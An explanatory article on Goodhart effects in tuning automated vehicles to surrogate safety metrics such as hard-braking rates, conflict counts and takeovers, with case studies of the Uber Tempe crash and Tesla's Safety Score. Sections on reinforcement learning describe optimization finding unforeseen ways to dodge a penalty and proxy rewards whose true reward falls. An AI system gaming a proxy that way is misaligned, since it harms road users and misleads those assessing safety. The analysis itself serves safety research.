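# Goodhart effects when automated vehicles are tuned to surrogate safety metrics

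## Safety proxies in driving and Goodhart's law

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. Its engineers change it constantly and need to know whether each change has made the vehicle safer. Crashes that injure or kill people are too rare to show this in the time they have, so they count more frequent events, such as hard braking, near misses, human takeovers and failures in simulation. These counts are surrogate safety metrics, and each is useful as long as it rises and falls with the risk of harm. But when developers tune the vehicle to improve a metric, some ways of improving it do nothing for safety and others reduce it. A Goodhart effect is this weakening or reversal of the link between a metric and its goal once someone optimizes the metric. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in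 monetary policy in 1975.

### Why crashes cannot guide weekly decisions

The best-known estimate of how much driving a safety claim needs comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Their benchmark is the human record in the United States in 2013: 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let R be the chance that a vehicle gets through one mile without a fatal failure. The chance of n clean miles in a row is then Rⁿ, and a developer who has driven n clean miles can claim reliability R with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ. Solved for the distance, that gives

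n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles' fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the easy case, since it assumes a perfect record. Measuring a fatality rate, or showing that it beats the human one, takes far more. Injuries and crashes are commoner and so need fewer miles, as these figures from Kalra and Paddock show:

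| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

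The distance needed also grows steeply as the improvement to be detected shrinks. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles to detect a 5% reduction in deaths. Most software updates presumably aim for changes of about that size.

Fleets are now larger than the hundred cars assumed in that calculation. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to company figures in Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). It drove 50 million of those miles after the end of March, or nearly four million a week. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives about two million a week, which is hard to reconcile with that total. Clubic notes that Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to isolate fatal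 crashes in its statistics.

Even a count of all crashes provides little data for a weekly decision. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. At four million miles a week, Waymo's rate means about five crashes. A change that prevented a fifth of them would reduce the weekly count by one, but chance alone moves that count by about two in either direction. The count also depends on judgement. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* (2026) reports the institute's estimate that only 22% of 736 reported crashes were ones an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waiting for more data only partly solves the problem, because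 the fleet is running different software by the time the miles have accumulated.

### Hard braking, conflicts and takeovers

Ben Simpson, a safety researcher at the British transport laboratory TRL, divides safety metrics into lagging ones, such as crashes, and leading ones, which measure the behavior and near misses that come before harm.

A hard-braking event is a deceleration beyond a set threshold. Each source sets its own threshold, so published rates may not be comparable. Hard braking is used as a safety metric because a driver who looks ahead and keeps a distance seldom has to brake hard. But it is also the right response to a child who runs into the road. A single rate therefore combines late reactions, correct emergency stops and phantom braking, which is hard braking with no real threat ahead. The rate may not reflect real hazards that the system fails to respond to in time.

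A traffic conflict is an encounter in which two road users would collide if neither changed speed or path. Analysts usually grade it by time-to-collision (TTC), the gap between the two divided by their closing speed. For example, a car 20 meters behind another and gaining on it at 10 meters per second has a TTC of two seconds. Analysts count the encounters in which TTC falls below some limit. Simpson notes that near misses have no widely accepted definition and that the right limit may vary by situation.

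A takeover is a human taking control from the system. California's reporting term, disengagement, also covers the system handing control back. Simpson considers disengagement the most widespread leading metric and an over-used one, since the same system will disengage more often in a dense city than on a quiet motorway. A count of disengagements also doesn't show how many would have led to a crash without the human. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyze an incident afterwards to try to assess what the vehicle would have done and whether a crash would have followed.

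The main weakness of all three is their link to harm. Simpson writes that developers have not gathered enough data from automated vehicles to establish how leading metrics relate to crashes, and that some metrics that work for human drivers may apply differently to an ADS. When TRL assessed candidate metrics, it asked whether each had a recognized link to an adverse event, was reliable and measurable, avoided encouraging bad driving, and could not be manipulated. Developers wanted help with such questions early on. Uber's self-driving unit approached RAND for a framework for measuring safety in the summer of 2017, before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018.

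### How a metric comes to shape the driving

A logged hard-braking rate can affect a vehicle only if it reaches the software or the people who write the software. This can happen in at least six ways.

Perception software typically attaches a confidence to each object it reports, and a detection threshold sets how high that confidence must be before the vehicle reacts. Raising the threshold stops the car from braking for plastic bags and steam, but it also makes the car brake later, or not at all, for a pedestrian whom its sensors pick up poorly.

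Another is the planner, the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. A common design scores each candidate path by a weighted sum of costs, for instance

cost = w₁ × collision risk + w₂ × harsh deceleration + w₃ × delay,

and drives the cheapest. A larger w₂ makes for a smoother ride. Past some value, the planner will accept slightly more collision risk to spare the passengers a jolt. In reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial, a penalty for hard braking in the reward function plays much the same part as w₂. The difference is that training may turn up ways of avoiding the penalty that no engineer thought of.

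Release criteria also tune vehicles to a surrogate metric, but less visibly. Suppose managers approve a new version only if it brakes hard no more often than the old one. After a year of such decisions, the fleet consists of versions that passed that test, even if no line of code mentions the hard-braking rate.

The remaining routes, regulatory reports and staff targets, influence people's decisions. A company that must publish a count knows that investors and journalists will compare it with a rival's, and a team with a quarterly target has reason to prefer whichever fix improves the number soonest. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has a related worry that companies' public dashboards of aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations that play down edge cases and minor incidents.

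Monitoring a safety metric is different from optimizing it. An analyst monitoring the hard-braking rate sees it jump, pulls the recordings and finds out why. Optimizing means using the metric to choose which threshold, weight or software version to keep. It requires neither bad faith nor a learning algorithm. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model its simplest form as keeping every option that scores above a cut-off and discarding the rest. Optimization pressure ranges from very little, when choosing the better of two software versions, to a great deal, when running reinforcement learning over millions of simulated miles.

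### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart was discussing the Bank of England's attempts to steer the economy using past statistical relationships when he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is usually attributed to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in 1997. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin a year earlier and only its popularity to Strathern. Neither version explains why the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

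*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest form. A metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for favorable noise. Of twenty software versions, the one with the fewest takeovers is probably good, but it probably also had quieter test routes than the others. Every inexact metric has this problem, but the damage is limited because a developer who knows roughly how noisy the metric is can discount the winner's score accordingly.

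*Extremal* Goodhart appears when optimization pushes the system outside the range in which people have observed the link between proxy and safety. Human drivers who brake hard less often may also crash less, but a vehicle tuned to almost never brake hard is outside the range of those drivers' behavior, and it may have got there by not stopping for real hazards. The link can fail because the model of it was only approximately right, or because the world behaves differently at the extreme. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It says the extremal kind is harder to anticipate, because behavior can change sharply as optimization increases.

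In *causal* Goodhart, the intervention itself breaks the link between the metric and safety. If engineers cap the braking force in software, hard-braking events disappear but the hazards that caused them remain. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of metric manipulation to a teacher who raises grades by changing them in the grade book. Engineers can break the link this way even when they understand how braking relates to danger, because they are changing the braking instead of the hazards.

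*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. For example, a company that must report disengagements to a regulator can move its test miles to easy roads or instruct its safety drivers to wait longer before they intervene. Either change improves the reported metric but makes it less informative to the regulator.

### When optimizing a proxy helps, stalls or does harm

Mathematicians have asked how bad the effect can get. If G is the true goal and M is the metric, both scaled so that higher is better, then M = G + ξ, where ξ is the error. In driving, G could be safety and M the hard-braking rate with its sign reversed. The effect on G of pushing M ever higher depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often ξ takes very large values. Such values are extremely rare under a normal distribution but occur occasionally under a heavy-tailed one, such as a power law.

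El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, first assume that the error in the measure M is independent of the goal G. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers fades, but extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, G rises and then levels off, so further optimization is useless. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, G rises, then drops back toward the value it would have had without optimization. This happens because top scores must come mostly from error, and the very highest come from cases with a low G, where the error had to be largest. But if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, M remains an excellent guide to G.

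El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, in unfavorable cases, even a metric that correlates with the goal at 0.9 does not justify choosing more narrowly than the top 49% of candidates. Safely picking the top 1% in those cases would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence and sort the outcomes by what becomes of the goal:

- benign: M loses its correlation with G at the top, but G still climbs to its maximum;
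- weak: G stays stuck somewhere below its maximum;
- strong: G falls to its minimum.

The 2024 paper separates weak from strong by whether the correlation fades to zero or turns negative, so the labels do not match exactly. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign even if the two are correlated. If they are uncorrelated and the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, about four fifths of a high score comes from the goal. But Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case where the outcome is strong, using a heavy-tailed error in which large errors go with low values of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already found that the outcome can be worse. Even an error that averages zero at every level of the goal can drive the goal down without limit if the error's tail is thickest where the goal is lowest.

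That last condition resembles a problem in driving. A vehicle that fails to detect pedestrians does not brake for them, so the error in its hard-braking score is large exactly where its driving is dangerous. This is only an analogy, because both papers derive their results from assumed distributions and neither fits them to vehicle data. Developers can use the theory to identify what they would have to measure, but not to determine which case a given driving metric falls into.

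Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test, because the experimenter knows the true goal in a toy environment. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) built small simulated environments, such as grids to cross and cliffs to avoid. They gave each one a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts, then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so the effect is common in these environments but far from universal.

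Their explanation is geometric. The behaviors available to the system form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function defines a direction of increasing reward. If the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is less than 90 degrees, optimizing the proxy at first improves both. Once the system reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. A driving system might reach this point after it has reduced hard braking by keeping longer gaps and slowing earlier. Once it has exhausted those means, it can reduce hard braking further only by cutting braking that was necessary.

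Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping optimization before the true reward starts to fall. It prevented the drop in all their experiments, but on average lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule requires an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. An experimenter can compute this bound in a toy environment, but a developer of automated vehicles would have to estimate it from expert judgement or from data on actual harm, and developers use proxies because such data are scarce.

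## Hard-braking rates

A hard-braking count includes both justified and unneeded (phantom) braking but leaves out real hazards that the vehicle doesn't respond to in time. Raising the vehicle's detection threshold therefore lowers the count whether or not it makes the vehicle safer.

### What happens as the braking threshold rises

An invented example shows how the parts of the count move. Suppose that in 100,000 miles a vehicle meets 1,000 harmless objects and 10 real threats, and that its software gives each one a threat score. The scores of harmless objects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Those of real threats have mean 3 and the same spread. The vehicle brakes hard whenever a score exceeds a threshold t. If Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, then

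hard brakes = 1,000 × (1 − Φ(t)) + 10 × (1 − Φ(t − 3))

missed threats = 10 × Φ(t − 3).

Suppose also that a missed threat has a 50% chance of ending in a crash, and an unneeded hard brake has a 1% chance, for instance because the car behind fails to stop.

| Threshold t | Unneeded hard brakes | Justified hard brakes | All hard brakes | Missed threats | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
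| 1 | 158.7 | 9.8 | 168 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 22.8 | 8.4 | 31 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 6 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Raising the threshold t from 1 to 2 makes the vehicle safer, because it removes 136 unneeded brakes while adding 1.4 missed threats. Raising it from 2 to 3 cuts hard braking by another four fifths but makes crashes two and a half times as frequent. A manager who sees only the total number of hard brakes would count both steps as progress. Expected crashes are lowest, at about 0.9, when t is near 1.7 and the vehicle still brakes hard about 51 times. At t = 3, four fifths of the remaining hard brakes are justified, so any further reduction would mostly remove braking that the vehicle needs.

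The count can also rise when the vehicle becomes safer. Suppose better sensors raise the average score of real threats from 3 to 4, and engineers leave the threshold at 2. The vehicle now responds to threats it used to miss, so it brakes hard about 33 times instead of 31, and expected crashes fall from 1.0 to 0.3. A release rule that forbids any increase in hard braking would block this version.

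The example is heavily simplified. It gives each object one score at one moment, whereas real software updates its estimate many times a second and can brake late as well as not at all. The vehicle can't avoid hard braking by slowing earlier or keeping a longer gap, as a good driver would. The example counts all crashes the same, although hitting a pedestrian is usually worse than being hit from behind at low speed. The numbers are made up, and the best threshold would be higher if threats were rarer or unneeded braking were more dangerous. Unneeded braking is hazardous enough to have led to recalls, so a developer has good reason to reduce it up to a point, but the hard-braking count doesn't show where that point is.

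### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental ADS struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. In its final report, HAR-19/03, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the vehicle's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

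Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was traveling at 44 mph, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registered an unknown object at 5.2 seconds. The classification then switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. At each switch the software discarded its record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighboring lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds it placed her fully in the vehicle's path, and steering around her was no longer possible.

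Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or changing the braking rate faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system began a one-second "action suppression", during which it did not brake while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber said it did this because false alarms could make the vehicle perform extreme maneuvers when there was no danger.

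After that second, the system braked up to its limit only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the vehicle hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Action suppression resembles a raised threshold, except that a hazard has to last a second instead of reaching a higher score. This can prevent unneeded braking, because a false alarm caused by a flicker in the sensor data may be gone within that second. But if the hazard is a real pedestrian, a vehicle traveling at 43 mph gets 19 meters closer to her during the delay. The cap on how quickly braking could build up also mattered, because at 5 m/s³ a vehicle takes 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained when the system recognized the emergency.

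The braking design was one of several causes of the crash. Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies that the software did not, but she was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB also cited Uber's inadequate safety culture and its decision to put one operator in each car instead of two.

The NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018 gave a simpler account, and much of the press coverage follows it. In the passage that Streetsblog (2018) quotes, Uber said that emergency braking maneuvers "are not enabled" under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Fortune (2018) likewise reported that the car had its automatic braking disabled. The final report makes clear that there were two braking systems:

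- Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber gave technical reasons for this: their radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to rank commands from two sources.
- Uber's own system could brake at up to 7 m/s². In an emergency it did so only after the one-second wait, and only if that much braking would prevent the collision.

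Herzberg's case did not meet the second condition, so the vehicle behaved as if it had no emergency braking. The two reports also give similar reasons for restricting emergency braking, one citing "erratic" behavior and the other extreme maneuvers after false alarms. They differ slightly on timing, with the preliminary report putting the recognition of the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the system as alerting the driver when suppression began, but according to the final report it gave no alert then.

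Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so the system might have done worse on the road.

The claim that Uber sacrificed safety for ride comfort has weaker support. Press reports of Uber's internal decisions relied on unnamed insiders. According to Streetsblog, the technology news site The Information cited two. One leak to The Information held that the software had dismissed Herzberg as a "false positive". 4brad's *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver*, a post on a blog about self-driving cars, notes that this claim is absent from the NTSB's account. The claim also fits poorly with the vehicle's data, because the system tracked her until the impact.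 The NTSB describes software designed to move the vehicle smoothly in ordinary driving, but the documented purpose of action suppression is to avoid extreme maneuvers after false alarms. The NTSB's description of the braking design mentions no target for hard-braking counts, although Uber reportedly had one for takeovers. The crash shows that suppressing false alarms can be dangerous, but it is not a documented case of engineers tuning a vehicle to a hard-braking rate.

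A system can suppress false alarms with less risk than Uber's did. 4brad's *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* argues that few false alarms remain once an object is very close, so a vehicle should use emergency braking there even if it can't at longer range. In the example, the threshold should fall as the distance shrinks. After the crash, Uber changed its system to brake up to its limit even when it could only soften a collision, not avoid it.

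### Tesla's Safety Score

Human drivers are a more direct example of people working to lower a hard-braking rate. In September 2021 Tesla began grading its owners' driving from 0 to 100. *Safety Score Beta*, Tesla's guide to the first version, lists five factors: forward collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, and forced shutdowns of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after the driver ignored warnings to pay attention. Hard braking meant slowing at more than 0.3 g, or by more than 6.7 mph in one second. Tesla divided the time a driver spent braking that hard by the time spent slowing at more than 0.1 g, and capped the result at 7.4%. It did not count braking while Autopilot was on.

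Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* gives the formula for predicted collisions per million miles as

P = 0.682854 × 1.014495ʷ × 1.127294ᵇ × 1.019630ᵃ × 1.001444ᶠ × 1.317958ᵈ

where w is the number of collision warnings per 1,000 miles, b, a and f are the percentages for braking, turning and following, and d is 1 after a forced shutdown and 0 otherwise. The score was 115.382324 − 22.526504 × P, so a driver with zeros throughout got exactly 100. From there, the first percentage point of hard braking cost about two points. Following too closely cost only 1.4 points even at its cap of 60%.

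A high score gave owners early access to the "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) beta, software that drove on city streets under the owner's supervision. According to Electrek, Elon Musk announced in October 2021 that about 1,000 owners with perfect scores would get it first, followed by those with 99 and below. They also needed to have driven more than 100 miles since September 25, CleanTechnica (2021) reported. Tesla later lowered the required score to 80. MobileSyrup reports that Tesla opened the beta in November 2022 to everyone in North America who had bought the option.

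CleanTechnica's *How to Get a Tesla Safety Score of 100* (2021) first advises drivers never to touch the brake pedal until the car has almost stopped. Its writer, a Tesla owner, would slow down on the way to a green light so that he could stop without the pedal if the light changed. Past a certain point he would speed up instead, to get through even if the light turned yellow. He insisted that the higher speed was legal and safe. He was also puzzled that a friend had a score of 100 with an unsafe-following figure of 14.5%. The formula largely explains this, since that figure took about a third of a point off the friend's score.

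Vice called the score a prime example of Goodhart's law and quoted a driver who said he was raising his by not braking for a cyclist who had crossed against a red light, and by circling the block a few times before going home. Extra laps can help because the metric is the share of braking time spent braking hard. A driver with two seconds of hard braking in 50 seconds of braking has a rate of 4%. Another 50 seconds of moderate braking lowers the rate to 2% without reducing the amount of hard braking.

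Other owners lost points for braking they considered correct. One recounts in CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Safety Score Algorithm Is Extremely Sensitive* that he stopped quickly for a badly timed yellow light and got 97 for the day. Teslarati describes a similar case at another light. InsideEVs reports that a third owner lost points for stopping when the car in front of him braked hard.

These are anecdotes from a small number of owners, many of them eager to join the beta, and the remark about the cyclist may have been a joke. None of them shows whether Tesla's drivers crashed more or less after the score was introduced. CleanTechnica's *I'd Bet Tesla's "Safety Score" Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021) reports that its writer spent a week and a half watching how he braked, turned and followed other cars, and believed that such attention made people safer. Jalopnik's *Tesla Is Now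 Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'* argues that scoring trains people to satisfy the algorithm, which seldom makes them better drivers. They could both be right about different drivers. Drivers can brake hard less often by leaving a longer gap, which makes them safer, or by speeding up to beat yellow lights, and they get the same credit either way.

Tesla has changed its Safety Score formula several times. Version 1.2, which Tesmanian described in 2022, counted hard-braking events instead of their duration, though later versions returned to duration. Version 2.0, in March 2023, stopped counting braking at a yellow light if the car detected the light, and added penalties for driving above 85 mph and for driving without a seatbelt. By then Tesla was using the score to set insurance premiums, and Electrek links the yellow-light change to an effort to make premiums fairer. *Tesla's Safety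 Score 2.0 Updates Make System More Fair For Insurance* (Loveday, 2023) suggests that the change may also discourage drivers from "flooring it" to get through yellow lights.

Tesla excludes hard braking for yellow lights from the rate, but warns that the cameras may miss some of those lights. It lists no similar exception for braking to avoid a cyclist or a car that stops suddenly. To exclude every justified hard brake, the car would have to recognize each one, and if it could do that reliably, the raw rate would be of little use.

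Meanwhile, hard braking has come to weigh more in the prediction. The figures below follow from the published formulas, including the one for version 3.0 in Tesla's *Safety Score*:

| Version | Rise in predicted collisions per percentage point of hard braking | Points lost for the first percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2021) | 12.7% | 2.0 |
| 2.1 | 18.3% | 2.6 |
| 2.2 | 23.6% | 5.2 |
| 3.0 | 25.9% | 4.9 |

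The versions are not strictly comparable, because Tesla also added and removed other factors. But Tesla repeatedly found, in data from billions of miles, that people who brake hard more often have more collisions. This supports using the hard-braking rate to identify risky drivers, but it does not show that a driver who stops braking for cyclists becomes less risky. Giving the rate a higher weight also increases the reward for not braking for them.

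Version 3.0 also gives every mile driven on FSD (Supervised), the beta's successor, a perfect 100 in the score on the app's main screen. An owner who scores 80 when driving manually and uses FSD for half the miles sees a 90, no matter how hard the software brakes.

### Hard braking as a sign of dangerous roads

Hard braking can also help find dangerous places. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google Research, compared hard-braking rates with crash rates on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. The braking data came from the wheel speeds of cars connected to Google's Android Auto during navigation, and the crash data came from ten years of police reports. Segments with at least one hard-braking event outnumbered those with a reported crash by 18 to 1. Braking may be the only usable signal on a quiet local road, where years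 may pass between crashes.

Within each road type, segments with higher hard-braking rates had higher crash rates on average. The researchers then fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for crash counts, that controlled for traffic volume, road type, ramps and the number of lanes. The association remained statistically significant in both states, but the coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and only 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a segment with twice the hard-braking rate had about 17% more crashes per mile driven in Virginia, but only 1.4% more in California. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in traffic, roads and driving habits may explain the gap.

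One case study is a stretch of US-101 in the San Francisco Bay Area where vehicles entering from another freeway and vehicles exiting to it must cross paths within 100 meters. It had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its hard-braking rate was over 70 times the average for California freeways. Earlier, researchers at Google and Virginia Tech trained a model to detect hard braking from phone sensors. Their paper, *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022), reports that these events correlated strongly with crashes.

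The 2026 study's braking data come from a recent month and its crash data from earlier years, so Li and colleagues caution that the relationship can reflect only fairly stable factors, such as road layout and local driving habits. This limits the use of the results for tuning a vehicle. The study compares places, and drivers on different roads probably respond to danger in roughly similar ways, so a place with more hard braking is likely to have more hazards. Raising a vehicle's braking threshold changes how it responds to those hazards but does not remove them.

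The invented example produces both patterns. If the threshold stays at 2 while the numbers of harmless objects and real threats double, as on a busier and more dangerous road, hard brakes rise from 31 to 62 and expected crashes from 1.0 to 2.0. Across roads, then, more braking goes with more crashes. On a single road, raising the threshold from 2 to 3 reduces braking but increases crashes. A researcher who measured the relationship across roads perfectly could still wrongly infer that raising the threshold reduces crashes.

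Developers can still use such maps to decide where to test and which recordings to examine, as long as the braking data come from vehicles whose response to danger stays much the same. Data from vehicles tuned to avoid hard braking would distort the map. In the example, a fleet with a threshold of 3 brakes hard 13 times on the more dangerous road, and a fleet with a threshold of 2 brakes hard 31 times on the ordinary road. A map built from those counts would show the more dangerous road as safer, even though that fleet's expected number of crashes there is about five times as high.

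## Conflict counts and time margins

A count of traffic conflicts, such as encounters with a time-to-collision (TTC) under 1.5 seconds, can include close encounters in which the vehicle never brakes, so it captures some late reactions that a hard-braking rate misses. A planner tuned to lower this count will usually keep larger margins, which makes it safer up to a point. But the planner can also lower the count by waiting longer or driving elsewhere, which may shift some of the danger to road users whose encounters nobody counts.

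### Ways to lower the count

TTC depends on closing speed, so two cars traveling at the same speed have no TTC, however close together they are. Suppose an automated car on a busy freeway drives at 30 meters per second and keeps a three-second gap, or 90 meters. Other drivers will use that space to change lanes. If one of them pulls in 10 meters ahead at 31 meters per second, the gap is growing and the conflict count stays at zero, although the automated car would have very little time to react if that driver braked. The automated car then slows down to restore its three-second gap, and the cars behind it must slow down too. If two of those cars nearly collide, the encounter may not appear in the automated car's log, because the automated car was not involved.

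Route choice has a similar effect. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 unprotected left turns a week (turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow), and one in ten produces a conflict. If the routing software replaces 600 of them with detours, conflicts at these turns fall from 100 to 40, though the vehicles are no better at turning. Passengers may be safer if the detours are easier. But replacing a left turn with three right turns takes the vehicle over more crosswalks. And if the company later needs the 600 turns to serve a new district, the conflicts will come back.

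### The cost of waiting for a longer gap

A planner that does make the turn can lower its count by demanding a longer gap in the oncoming traffic. Suppose oncoming cars arrive at random at an average rate of q per second, and the planner turns only if the next one is at least T seconds away. With random arrivals, the time X until the next car has the same distribution however long the vehicle has already waited. If X is at least T, the vehicle goes at once. If not, it waits X seconds for the car to pass and is back where it started. The mean wait W therefore satisfies

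W = ∫₀ᵀ x q e^(−qx) dx + (1 − e^(−qT)) W.

The integral equals (1 − e^(−qT)(1 + qT))/q. Collecting the terms in W and multiplying through by e^(qT) gives

W = (e^(qT) − 1 − qT)/q.

The table assumes q = 0.2, or one oncoming car every five seconds on average. It also assumes that the vehicle takes four seconds to clear the oncoming lane and that another car arrives behind it every ten seconds. The developer counts a conflict when an oncoming car reaches the crossing point less than 1.5 seconds after the vehicle has left it.

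| Required gap T | Chance that the next gap is long enough | Mean wait | Cars arriving behind during the wait | Turns with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 37% | 3.6 s | 0.4 | 10% |
| 8 s | 20% | 11.8 s | 1.2 | 0 |
| 12 s | 9% | 38 s | 3.8 | 0 |

Raising T from 8 to 12 seconds more than triples the wait but removes no conflicts, because a T of 5.5 seconds already brings the count to zero, at a mean wait of 4.5 seconds. At that setting the smallest margin has grown only from 1 second to 1.5, so the turns that used to count as conflicts have been replaced by turns that fall just outside the definition. If the developer instead counted every margin under five seconds as a conflict, the planner would need a T of nine seconds to reach zero, and the mean wait would be 16 seconds.

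The wait also grows steeply with traffic. At q = 0.3, a planner that requires a 12-second gap waits 107 seconds on average, which in practice means not making the turn. Real traffic is less random than this because signals bunch cars together, and oncoming drivers sometimes slow to let a vehicle through.

Drivers stuck behind a waiting vehicle may swing around it into another lane, or take a risky gap themselves once they reach the front. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reviews research in which pedestrians who had waited longer tended to accept shorter gaps, though drivers might behave differently. Chris Ludwick, a product manager at Waymo, told The Wall Street Journal in *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that vehicles become disruptive when they are too passive, but disruption does not necessarily mean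 crashes. The waiting vehicle's own conflict count would not include delays or conflicts between other drivers.

### The freezing robot problem

In the turning example, the planner assumes that oncoming drivers will do nothing to help. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, examined a similar assumption for robots that move through crowds. When the surroundings are complex enough, the robot's planner judges every path forward to be unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. Trautman and Krause called this the "freezing robot" problem.

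The planner freezes because it predicts each person's path separately. Its predictions become less certain the further ahead they reach, so the area each person might occupy grows until the areas together block every way through. Trautman (2013) explains in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot could still freeze even if it knew exactly where each person was heading. If several people walk toward it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. They would probably move apart to let it pass, but a planner that assumes they won't respond to it can't account for this.

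Trautman tested the idea with several planners in 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. At densities approaching one person per square meter, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one that expected people to make room. One robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. In these tests, the more pessimistic assumption about people made the robot slower and less safe.

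A car can rely on cooperation much less than a small indoor robot can. A person who hasn't noticed the car won't make room for it, and expecting them to could be fatal at road speeds. But as with the robot, if a planner minimizes predicted conflicts and leaves out other people's responses, standing still will often score best.

### Pedestrians and cars that always yield

People may also take advantage of a cautious car. Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to analyze how pedestrians interact with automated vehicles in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, and presented the argument to a wider audience in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. Pedestrians today usually give way even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose in a collision and can't be sure that the driver is sober and paying attention. If they know that a car will always stop,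 they can step out whenever it has enough distance to brake. According to UC Santa Cruz, where he worked on the model, Millard-Ball thinks this could encourage neighborhoods designed around walking, but could also slow automated vehicles in cities enough to hold back their adoption.

If he is right, tuning for fewer conflicts could partly defeat itself, because larger margins would make pedestrians bolder and the planner would then have to yield more often to keep its conflict count down. Pedestrians might also act as boldly around cars with human drivers, who do not always stop.

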